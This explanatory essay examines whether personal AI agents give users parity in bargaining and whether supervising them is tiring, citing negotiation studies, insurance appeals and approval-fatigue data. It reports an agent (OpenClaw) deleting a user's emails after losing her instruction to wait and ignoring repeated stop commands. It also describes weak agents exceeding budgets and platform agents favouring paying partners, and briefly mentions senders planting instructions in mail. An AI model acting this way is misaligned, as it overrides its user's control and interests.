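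## Does having an agent put people on equal terms in bargaining?

When an insurer offers $6,000 to settle a claim, a triage agent can make sure its user sees the offer in time and doesn't decide in a hurry. But getting a better offer takes bargaining, and the insurer's software can reply at any hour and wait as long as necessary. Supporters of personal agents hope that an agent on the user's side would cancel out this advantage and create parity, where neither side gains merely from having more stamina or the capacity to send more messages. Whether an agent can do this depends on why its user would otherwise have given in.

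### The value of patience

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published what is still the standard model of bargaining with delay. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain. A side that refuses an offer makes the next one a round later. Each round of delay makes the gain worth less to both sides. The number δ measures a side's patience. If a side's δ is 0.90, a dollar agreed in the next round is worth as much to it as 90 cents agreed now.

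Let *x* be the share that side 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share that side 2 keeps when it does. Side 2 accepts any offer that is worth at least as much as waiting a round and getting *y*, which is worth δ2 × *y* today. Side 1 offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ2 × *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ1 × *x*. Putting the two together gives the first proposer's share:

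*x* = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1 × δ2)

Suppose that settling out of court would save an insurer and a claimant $10,000 between them, and they bargain over how to split it. The insurer has a δ of 0.99 and makes the first offer. The claimant, who is tired of the dispute, has a δ of 0.90. The insurer then keeps 92% of the gain. Letting the claimant make the first offer raises their share only from 8% to 9%. In the model the two sides agree at once, but the claimant still gets less because both sides can work out that a delay would hurt the claimant more.

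If the claimant uses a tireless agent to bargain, and this raises their δ (how patient they are) to 0.99, the split is about even. This is the best argument that agents create parity, because the insurer's only advantage was patience, and software makes it easy for the claimant to be patient too.

But the claimant may be impatient both because each round means another evening of paperwork and because they need the money for rent. An agent takes over the paperwork, but the claimant still needs the money. The table shows what the claimant gets if the agent removes only some of the impatience.

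| Claimant's δ | Insurer's share | Claimant's part of the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 92% | $830 |
| 0.95 | 84% | $1,600 |
| 0.98 | 67% | $3,290 |
| 0.99 | 50% | $4,970 |

If tedium accounts for half of what the claimant loses in each round, the agent raises the claimant's δ from 0.90 to 0.95. That roughly doubles the claimant's share, but the insurer still keeps 84%, because the claimant loses 5% per round and the insurer only 1%. If the claimant is impatient only because of the rent, δ stays at 0.90 and the agent doesn't increase the claimant's share.

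Bargaining faster doesn't help either. If two agents exchange offers ten times as quickly, each side loses about a tenth as much by waiting for the next round. With δ at 0.999 for the insurer and 0.99 for the claimant, the insurer still gets 91%.

### Starting earlier and asking around

An agent can sometimes make a person's need for a deal less urgent. Shahidi and colleagues note that classic bargaining models assume people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce, whereas an agent is limited by computing power. It can therefore start negotiating earlier, hold many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. They give the example of an agent that begins bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. A tenant who starts almost a year and a half ahead has time to refuse a bad offer. Starting early isn't possible when the need is sudden, such as when a boiler breaks.

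Parallel negotiations help by giving the user alternative offers. If a second landlord offers terms that would give the tenant 30% of the gain, and the tenant can accept at once, the first landlord has to offer at least as much, however impatient the tenant is. But this works only where there are several possible counterparties. A patient can't take an existing claim to another insurer, and a tenant can't ask a different landlord to return the deposit. In these disputes, a company can gain a lot by waiting, and the agent has no rival offer to use against it.

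Agents could also hide how urgent a matter is. In Rubinstein's model, each side knows how patient the other is, and people often reveal their impatience by replying within minutes or mentioning that rent is due. An agent can reply at the same steady pace whatever its user's situation. This is less useful when the other side already knows the urgency, as a health insurer does when it has the date of the user's operation on file.

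Some companies don't bargain at all. With these companies, the user can only accept the terms or do without, so an agent's ability to keep negotiating without tiring is of little use.

### How AI negotiators respond to patience

Language models may not bargain as the theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a wholesale order for up to ten rounds. The prompts gave both agents each side's δ and most of the other relevant numbers, but only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods would be.

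In the main runs, each model bargained against a copy of itself. When the buyer had a δ of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, the buyer should in theory have got about 13% of the gain, but the AI buyers got 40%. When these values were swapped, the buyer should have got 91% but got 71%. For all nine models, the results were closer to an even split than theory predicted.

This helps people in a hurry if the company's agent has the same habit, but a company can look for an agent that doesn't. Gemini-3-Pro, for instance, opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gain when it faced other companies' models, and it did better against such rivals than GPT-5.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did.

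Patience still made a large difference. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to 67% depending on which side was more patient. Switching which side had the stronger model changed the share by about 17 percentage points. Individual deals varied a lot. In the main runs, patience, model strength, the level of demand and which side proposed first together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share.

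Liang and Xu tested whether users do better when their agent acts more or less patient than they are. They varied the agent's δ, a measure of patience in which higher values mean more willingness to wait. For sellers with a true δ of 0.7, giving the agent 0.9 produced the best average result with seven of the nine models. For buyers with the same true δ, 0.9 was best with only three models, while four did best with the true figure and two with a lower one. Holding out can win a larger share, but the user can lose more from the delay than they gain.

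These agents bluffed under favourable conditions, because the prompt presented the false figure to the other side as a fact. A real company would have to guess whether the agent's patience was genuine. The study doesn't show what happens when one side's urgency is secret, as it usually is for someone behind on the rent.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents buy and sell real belongings on people's behalf. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person then got an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack without asking their users for approval.

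Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference or which market would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in their things and exchanged them.

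The table shows how people represented by Opus fared compared with people represented by Haiku.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 points higher | No, narrowly |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
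| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.2 points higher | No |
| Fairness of a deal (4 = fair to both) | 4.05 against 4.06 | Not reported, but nearly identical |

The price gaps cost people with the weaker model 12% to 13% of the average sale price, which was only $20.05. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The averages may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding people who would pay more.

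Participants didn't notice the disadvantage, even though they rated the deals after seeing their results from all four markets, which is more than an ordinary user would see. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Someone who sells a broken bike for $38 has no particular reason to think it could have sold for $65.

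Telling an agent to negotiate hard made no significant difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Their items weren't clearly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Liang and Xu's finding that one number in the prompt, δ, could matter more than the choice of model. "Negotiate hard" describes a manner, whereas δ specifies what each round of waiting is worth, and in their study the other side knew the number too. Anthropic also mentions earlier research in which people's prompting affected how well their agents performed. A user would probably do better to give an agent a lowest acceptable price and a deadline for getting the money than to ask it to be tough.

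The market was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with their colleagues, and one of them asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted people to think he was nice. None of them was short of rent money or facing a company that was trying to wear them down. The experiment is good evidence that a weaker agent can cost its user money without the user noticing, but it shows little about what a determined opponent could do.

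Even the stronger model sometimes misjudged what its user needed. One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned.

### The price of a weaker agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had studied the same problem in a harsher setting. The team included Pentland, who proposed the loyal agents described earlier. They had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

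The study used DeepSeek-R1 as its strong model and compared deals that every pairing had completed. Weak buyers paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. These percentages mostly reflect houses, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. Some of the weak models, such as GPT-3.5, were already old at the time.

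If the pattern holds for newer models, it matters most to people selling something, such as a used car or their own work. A buyer with a weak agent would lose about $400 on a $20,000 car. In Project Deal, however, buyers lost almost as much from a weak agent as sellers did, so the difference between buyers and sellers may depend on the market.

A generous budget could hurt the user too. Buyers' agents got discounts almost nine percentage points larger with the lowest budgets than with the highest. Part of this difference is automatic, since an agent that stays within a low budget can only agree to low prices. But agents with high budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some told the seller their budget when asked, and the seller then used it as a starting point, even when it was above the retail price. The stronger models didn't pay more than retail, but it still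 seems wise not to tell an agent the most one could pay.

Weak agents also made deals that their instructions ruled out. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini bargained in Liang and Xu's negotiations, 36% of the time they reached agreements in which one side expected to lose money, although the prompt told them to refuse such terms. The strongest models from each company never did this when bargaining against copies of themselves. A few lines of ordinary code could protect users of cheap models from the worst mistakes by checking a price against a limit before the agent accepts it.

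Models differ in more than strength. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies, Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the gain as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91%, partly because the seller was soft, though the result could easily be mistaken for skilled buying. An agent's results against itself are therefore a poor guide to how it will do against a company's agent.

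### Taking the first offer

An agent that can negotiate with a hundred sellers at once is useful only if it waits for their answers. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market to see how agents shop. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for the proposal they chose. The researchers measured the customers' gains as the value of suitable purchases minus their price.

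Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three businesses that best matched each request. In a more realistic search, where agents had to write their own queries and sort through the results, the major commercial models still got better results than picking the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

But the agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In Rubinstein's terms, these agents behaved as if they had hardly any patience. Businesses facing such customers would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices.

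When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve the results. With more conversations under way, an unsuitable business was more likely to answer first, and the agent was likely to take its offer.

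This weakens the argument about parallel bargaining, at least for agents acting on their default behaviour. The market was artificial, and the exact figures are probably out of date because the models are from 2025. However, later experiments found related tendencies. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favoured options they saw first. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced the opening offers of agents on the opposite side, even though they did not have to consider it.

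In Liang and Xu's negotiations, by contrast, buyers got 54% of the gain when they proposed first and 53% when they proposed second. Those agents had most of the relevant numbers, so an opening offer may matter more when an agent has little other information. To guard against both problems, a user could have the agent write down a target price before it reads any offers and block it from accepting one until a set number have arrived or a set time has passed. Ordinary software can enforce this wait even if the model would accept an offer sooner.

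### Appealing an insurer's refusal

American health insurance gives some idea of what happens outside experiments when people use AI against an institution. Insurers increasingly use algorithms to evaluate claims, and patients have begun using language models to write appeals. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, calls this a "robotic tug-of-war" over who gets care and who pays for it.

Many insurance refusals stand because nobody challenges them. *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* (Rogin, Mufson and Immell) reports that fewer than 1% of refusals under Affordable Care Act plans led to an appeal in 2023. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21% said that they or a family member had been refused coverage in the past year. About half of those had appealed. The survey's appeal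 rate is probably so much higher because people remember the refusals that mattered, while claims data include many small ones.

Some critics think that insurers count on people giving up. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about care for older patients leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appeals against UnitedHealth's refusals succeeded. Even if that is true, the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An insurer that loses most appeals can still save money by refusing claims if hardly anyone appeals.

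*AI Fights Insurance Denials* (2025) describes one striking success. A patient named Nixdorf had been waiting nine months when she sent her insurer, Premera, an appeal for a drug, written with the help of AI. Premera approved the drug two days later. She had also sent the letter to her state's governor and attorney general and to several federal agencies, so it's hard to know whether Premera responded to her argument or to the letter's other recipients.

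Claimable, a company that writes and files such appeals for $50, sometimes uses the same method. According to *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026), it sends some letters to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the insurer. This may stop working if thousands of patients do it, because these extra recipients would then be flooded with letters too.

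Claimable reports a success rate of more than 80%, and another service, Counterforce Health, reports 70% to 75%. IntuitionLabs warns that these are marketing claims rather than independent research. Success rates for appeals in general also vary by plan. According to Unell, about 35% succeed under Affordable Care Act plans and more than 80% under Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people. Without knowing which patients and plans the services deal with, nobody can tell how much the AI improves an appeal's chances.

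AI could do much more by increasing the number of appeals. If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, people appeal 1% of the refusals and 35% of the appeals succeed, the insurer reverses three or four refusals. If an agent gets people to appeal 20% of the refusals, and weaker cases bring the success rate down to 25%, the insurer reverses 50. The increase comes from appeals that people would otherwise have been too tired to write, so the agent doesn't have to argue better than a person would.

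Insurance appeals suit an agent well because paperwork deters many people, and an agent can do it for them. The patient also has a contract to point to and can easily see whether the insurer has paid. But although an agent can write the appeal in minutes, it can't make the patient any more able to wait for the answer, because they still need treatment and still have bills. Unell reports that some people who appealed said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while they waited.

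A rule limiting how long insurers can wait helps with this part of the problem. Some insurers must now decide urgent requests for approval within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and give a specific reason for a refusal, according to IntuitionLabs. The rule doesn't cover drugs, so it wouldn't have shortened Nixdorf's nine months.

### When are the terms equal?

When one colleague sells another a bicycle and the same model bargains for both, they are on nearly equal terms. Neither badly needs the deal, and both can look up what similar bicycles cost. In a dispute with a company, at least one of these conditions is usually missing.

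Differences in model quality may be the easiest inequality to fix. Saving about $400 on a car doesn't justify a personal agent that costs more than $1,000 a month. An ordinary current model with a firm price limit should be enough for most purchases, if its supplier doesn't steer it towards particular sellers. For someone selling a house or settling a serious injury claim, a few percent of the total is worth much more, so it makes sense to pay for the best model available.

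Users also need a way to notice a bad result, and Project Deal suggests that they can't rely on their own sense of fairness for this. They could compare the price with what other people paid, which is one reason to pool information as Pentland proposes. They could also give the record of the negotiation to a different company's model and ask what it would have refused. Both checks are quick, but they add to the user's work.

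Differences in need are the hardest to remove, because the remedy usually has to come from outside the negotiation. Savings, an early start, a partial payment while the dispute continues, or a legal deadline for the company can help. Without any of these, a claimant who needs $3,000 for rent by Friday may have to accept a poor settlement on Thursday, even if they have the better negotiator.

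## Does supervising the agent become exhausting in its turn?

The user of an agent that sorts mail, answers it or negotiates prices has to tell the agent what matters, answer its questions, look for wanted messages among those it discarded, and correct its mistakes. Whether this is less tiring than reading the mail depends mostly on how often the agent asks questions and how much of its work the user checks.

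### The work that delegation creates

According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent may not learn everything its user wants, because people can't describe their preferences fully or consistently and agents misread some of what people do describe. Both problems get worse as a person cares about more things. Someone selling a house mainly has to weigh price against speed, but a buyer may also care about the commute, the schools, the layout and the resale value. Sorting mail is more like buying a house, because almost anything can turn out to matter.

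The user's daily load is a sum:

reading delivered mail + stating preferences + answering escalations + checking discarded mail + repairing mistakes.

In the earlier example, a user receives 120 messages a day, which take an hour to read at 30 seconds each. If the user wants 20 of them, an agent with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate delivers 21 messages and discards 99. The table compares two ways of supervising the agent. All its figures are assumed except the reading time.

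| Daily work | Relaxed user | Cautious user |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 21 delivered messages | 10.5 min | 10.5 min |
| Stating preferences | 2 min | 5 min |
| Answering escalations, at 1 minute each | 5 min (5 questions) | 30 min (30 questions) |
| Checking discarded mail, at 10 seconds each | 3.3 min (20 messages) | 16.5 min (all 99) |
| Repairing mistakes, on average | 3 min | 1 min |
| Total | 24 min | 63 min |

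The relaxed user saves 36 minutes a day, while the cautious user would do slightly better to read the mail directly. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, says in Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that, in her experience, most people either trust agents too much and have to clean up afterwards, or check every output and wonder why AI has given them more work.

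The relaxed user's saving also depends on which wanted messages the agent discards. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting a break-even cost, the time saved divided by the number of extra errors. Before counting time spent on repairs, the relaxed user saves about 39 minutes a day, and the agent wrongly discards about one wanted message a day. The agent is therefore worth using if each such mistake takes up less than 39 minutes of the user's time on average. One lapsed insurance policy that takes ten hours to sort out would cancel more than two weeks of savings.

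Close supervision becomes impossible in a flood. If 1,000 messages arrive in a day, the same agent discards about 961 of them, and the user would need two hours and 40 minutes to glance at all the discarded ones.

### The price of justified trust

The obvious alternative is to check a random sample. Let the miss rate be the share of discarded messages that the user wanted. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of finding no wanted messages in *n* random checks is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

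*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

A user who checks 300 discarded messages and finds nothing wanted can conclude that the agent wrongly discards fewer than about 1 in every 100 messages it throws away. At ten seconds per message, the check takes 50 minutes, nearly as long as reading a normal day's mail. The agent could still be losing up to 30 wanted messages in every 3,000 it discards.

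That is a weak guarantee when wanted messages are rare. At 1,000 messages a day, the agent discards about 3,000 in three days. The user wants only 60 of the messages that arrive in that time, so losing 30 would mean losing half. An agent that missed four of the 20 wanted messages every day would still pass the 300-message check 29% of the time. Establishing a limit of one in 1,200 would require 3,600 clean checks, which would take ten hours.

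The user can spread the work out. Ten random checks a day take less than two minutes and add up to 300 in a month. Checking the messages that the agent nearly delivered should turn up more mistakes per minute, but it can't give the same guarantee about the other messages the agent withheld.

Drafts need checking too, and a better agent doesn't reduce that work as much as one might expect. Lijo models a person who looks for an error in an AI's draft. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose κ is five minutes, a missed error wastes ten hours, and fixing one in time takes ten minutes. A user who wants to minimise the total time spent should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and for less than a minute if 1% do. The better agent saves time, but about 0.85% of drafts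 go out with an error in both cases because the user checks the better agent's drafts less. The user should stop checking only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and establishing that takes 352 clean drafts in a row.

In this model, trusting the agent too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. When the true error rate is 10%, a user who underestimates it tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating it tenfold wastes only seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect of underestimating errors on an AI reviewer, which may behave differently from a person, using drafts that contained nine figures each. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of the drafts, instead of none.

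People do seem to look less carefully once they know an agent's opinion. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some saw verdicts from Microsoft's triage agent. Bono had planted errors among these verdicts, including malicious emails that the agent appeared to have cleared. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent.

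If a user overlooked wanted messages at the same 46% rate, checking 300 discarded messages and finding none they wanted would only show that fewer than about 1.8% of discarded messages were wanted, or 55 in every 3,000. A fairer check would mix discarded messages with delivered ones and not tell the user which were which.

But the same trial gives the best evidence that a triage agent can save its supervisors time. Bono estimates that analysts would find up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute if they reviewed only the emails the agent had marked as malicious. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail, the figure was about three. Most of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared. Bono recommends skipping them because analysts mostly agree with the agent about them. That is sensible for a security team with a large backlog, but nobody would then find the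 malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared.

### Approving without looking

An agent that asks before it acts seems safer only if the user reads the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

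A test with 1,053 paid testers is more telling. Partway through a coding session, they received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered at least 50 requests. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

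The testers got worse, but Andersson and colleagues found no decline among Swedish nurses over a shift. One likely reason for the difference is that each of the nurses' callers had a real problem to assess, while almost every request the testers saw was safe to approve. People can learn that checking is pointless even when they aren't tired. The Uber contractor had to answer similar requests, but an attacker was sending them.

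Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automated systems less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions also did not eliminate a related tendency to follow a decision aid when it is wrong. Someone who supervises an agent while doing other work is dividing their attention in the way that leads to complacency.

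Something similar happened over two years at a software company whose developers took up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers, whose colleagues normally review each proposed code change. Proposals tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of proposals reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three proposals a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

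The company let AI reviewers take over much of the work, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The lighter review may therefore have done little harm, though He and colleagues point out that reversals are a crude measure and miss many defects. The human reviewers gave most of the extra proposals less attention instead of working twice as hard. An overloaded user of a mail agent will probably do the same, so the cautious user may spend ten minutes on the 30 questions and catch very little.

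People still think about some questions. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Plans come up less often and give the user something to disagree with. A mail agent could likewise ask once whether to archive all newsletters older than a month, instead of asking about each of 40 newsletters. The user is more likely to read the single question, but a wrong answer affects all 40 messages.

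### The deleted mailbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost part of her inbox to her own agent in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises the older part of a conversation to make room for more, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

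OpenClaw started deleting emails. Over about three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman writes that it deleted the whole inbox.

Yue had taken more care than most users would, though she called it a "rookie mistake". She works on AI safety, and Goldman reports that she had tried the agent on the test inbox for weeks. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

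Her weeks of testing could not reveal a fault that appeared only in a large inbox. The 300-message check is also limited to the kinds of mail and the conditions in its sample. An agent that behaves well in a quiet month may behave differently in a flood, when it has far more text to keep track of.

Yue had also chosen the most cautious arrangement, in which the agent proposes and the user decides. It failed because the restriction was only a sentence in the conversation. An account setting that let the agent read and label mail but not delete it would have kept working no matter what the agent forgot. This kind of limit only has to be set up once, so it takes much less attention than approving each action.

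Afterwards the agent saved a rule to its memory forbidding bulk operations on email without explicit approval. The rule may last longer than an instruction in a conversation, but it still works only if the model reads and follows it.

### Will the agent stop asking?

Supporters of personal agents can reply that most of the supervision comes at the beginning, just as a new human assistant asks a lot of questions in the first month. *Guardian Angels* predicts that the questions will fall to a few hard ones a day. It relies partly on a method called DAgger, in which the agent acts, its user corrects it in the situations it encounters, and the agent trains on the corrections. Under certain assumptions, mathematical bounds limit how much worse such a learner does than the person it imitates.

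Gwern doesn't expect ordinary chatbots to learn this way, because they make the smallest possible fix when someone corrects them. If a user says an email about a school trip was urgent, a chatbot might start delivering emails about school trips but not one about a change to the school bus.

Google's Priority Inbox and Lucca's classifier showed that personal data improves sorting. But the reply depends on the agent asking fewer questions over months without a rise in missed messages, and neither result shows that this happens.

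An agent that asks fewer questions may have learned what its user wants, or the user may have given up answering, and the two look the same from the outside. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

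An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that they had switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong.

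Waiting for signs of trouble is a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent, because users usually notice when a program doesn't work. If an agent discards an email, though, the user may find out only when someone complains, if anyone does.

A further problem arises when the user's priorities change. Someone who has ignored recruiters for years may decide to look for a new job, but the agent still rates recruiters' messages as very unlikely to be wanted, so it doesn't ask. If it bases that estimate on past behaviour, and the user ignored 200 such messages before marking ten as wanted, the estimate is still only 10 in 210, or 4.8%. This is just below the 5% threshold for a message whose loss would lose the user ten minutes, so the agent keeps discarding them.

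Random checks would be slow to reveal this. If three of the 1,000 messages a user receives each day are from recruiters, a user who checks ten discarded messages a day would take about a month, on average, to find one from a recruiter.

An agent that considered only the last 20 messages from recruiters would adapt after one or two corrections. But an agent with such a short memory might also discard a yearly insurance renewal because the user had ignored the insurer's last 20 advertisements. The simplest solution is for the user to say, "I'm looking for a job." An agent that follows written instructions can act on this at once, as long as the user thinks of telling it. People's lives keep changing, so they will always have to update the agent, but this need not take more than a few minutes a week.

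### Dependence and lost skill

Long use of an agent could also make its user worse at supervising it. Someone who rarely sees a scam gets little practice at recognising one, yet the agent will escalate the most convincing scams for the user to judge.

One month-long study points in this direction. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then immediately judged new items alone. Discussing an item improved their judgements of it by 21% on average, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

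It isn't clear that the participants had lost any skill. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot in each session did not change significantly. All of them used the chatbot, so waning interest could also explain the decline.

Comparisons with people who had no AI give mixed results. In a reading experiment with 168 participants, described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), those who had worked with AI solved 76% of the problems after losing access to it, while the control group solved 89% and skipped fewer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who had learned a new tool with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. The losses were mostly among those who had handed the work to the AI, while those who had engaged with it tended to keep what they learned.

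On the other hand, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who had access to AI during a study session did better on a test taken without it, and that a smaller gain remained a week later. None of these experiments involved email, but using a triage agent is more like delegating work than studying with a tutor, because the agent is meant to spare the user from thinking about most messages.

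Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The paper is more concerned with people who come to hold false beliefs or act against their own values. The Anthropic-led study used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. For each type of harm it tracked, including handing many personal decisions to the AI, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed a severe risk. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

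Some of these users asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative, sent its words unchanged and regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical reaction. The study found signs of people acting against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, but it could detect such cases only if the person came back to the same conversation and said so. An agent that answers personal mail would make such messages easier to send, and its user might not read them first.

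Users' ratings would be a poor way to detect problems. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Project Deal's participants likewise didn't notice when a weaker agent was costing them money. A user who wants to know whether they can still manage without the agent could occasionally sort a day's mail by hand and compare the results with the agent's, though this would take another hour of reading.

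## Whose interests does the agent serve, and can senders turn it?

An agent can also fail its user because someone else profits from the failure, whereas most of the mistakes described so far benefit nobody. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would break the legal duty of loyalty.

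A mail agent could favour someone in the same way without buying anything. In the earlier example, about 20 of a day's 980 unwanted messages get through by mistake. If the supplier also let through an advertising partner's offer, the user would see one more message and couldn't tell which one somebody had paid for. A sender with no such deal can try to control the agent directly by writing a message containing instructions that it follows.

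### Platform agents and agent advocates

Many of the companies that supply personal agents already run the shops, search engines and mailboxes that those agents use. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar call an agent that such a company controls a platform agent. An agent advocate is controlled by its user and serves only that user's interests.

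A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes between two. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar see today's platforms as go-betweens that also work for themselves and set the rules of the exchange. eBay, for instance, forbids users to swap contact details and looks for those who try, which keeps their deals on its site.

Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to strengthen the platforms' position. Targeted advertising now works on averages, and very few people click on any given advertisement. An agent that has handled someone's messages and purchases for years would have almost as much information about them as a close friend, so the company that owns it could manipulate them far more precisely. People who leave their shopping to an agent would also have fewer chances to check things themselves or bypass the platform, for example by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. Switching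 agents would get harder every year, because a new one would have to learn the user's habits from scratch.

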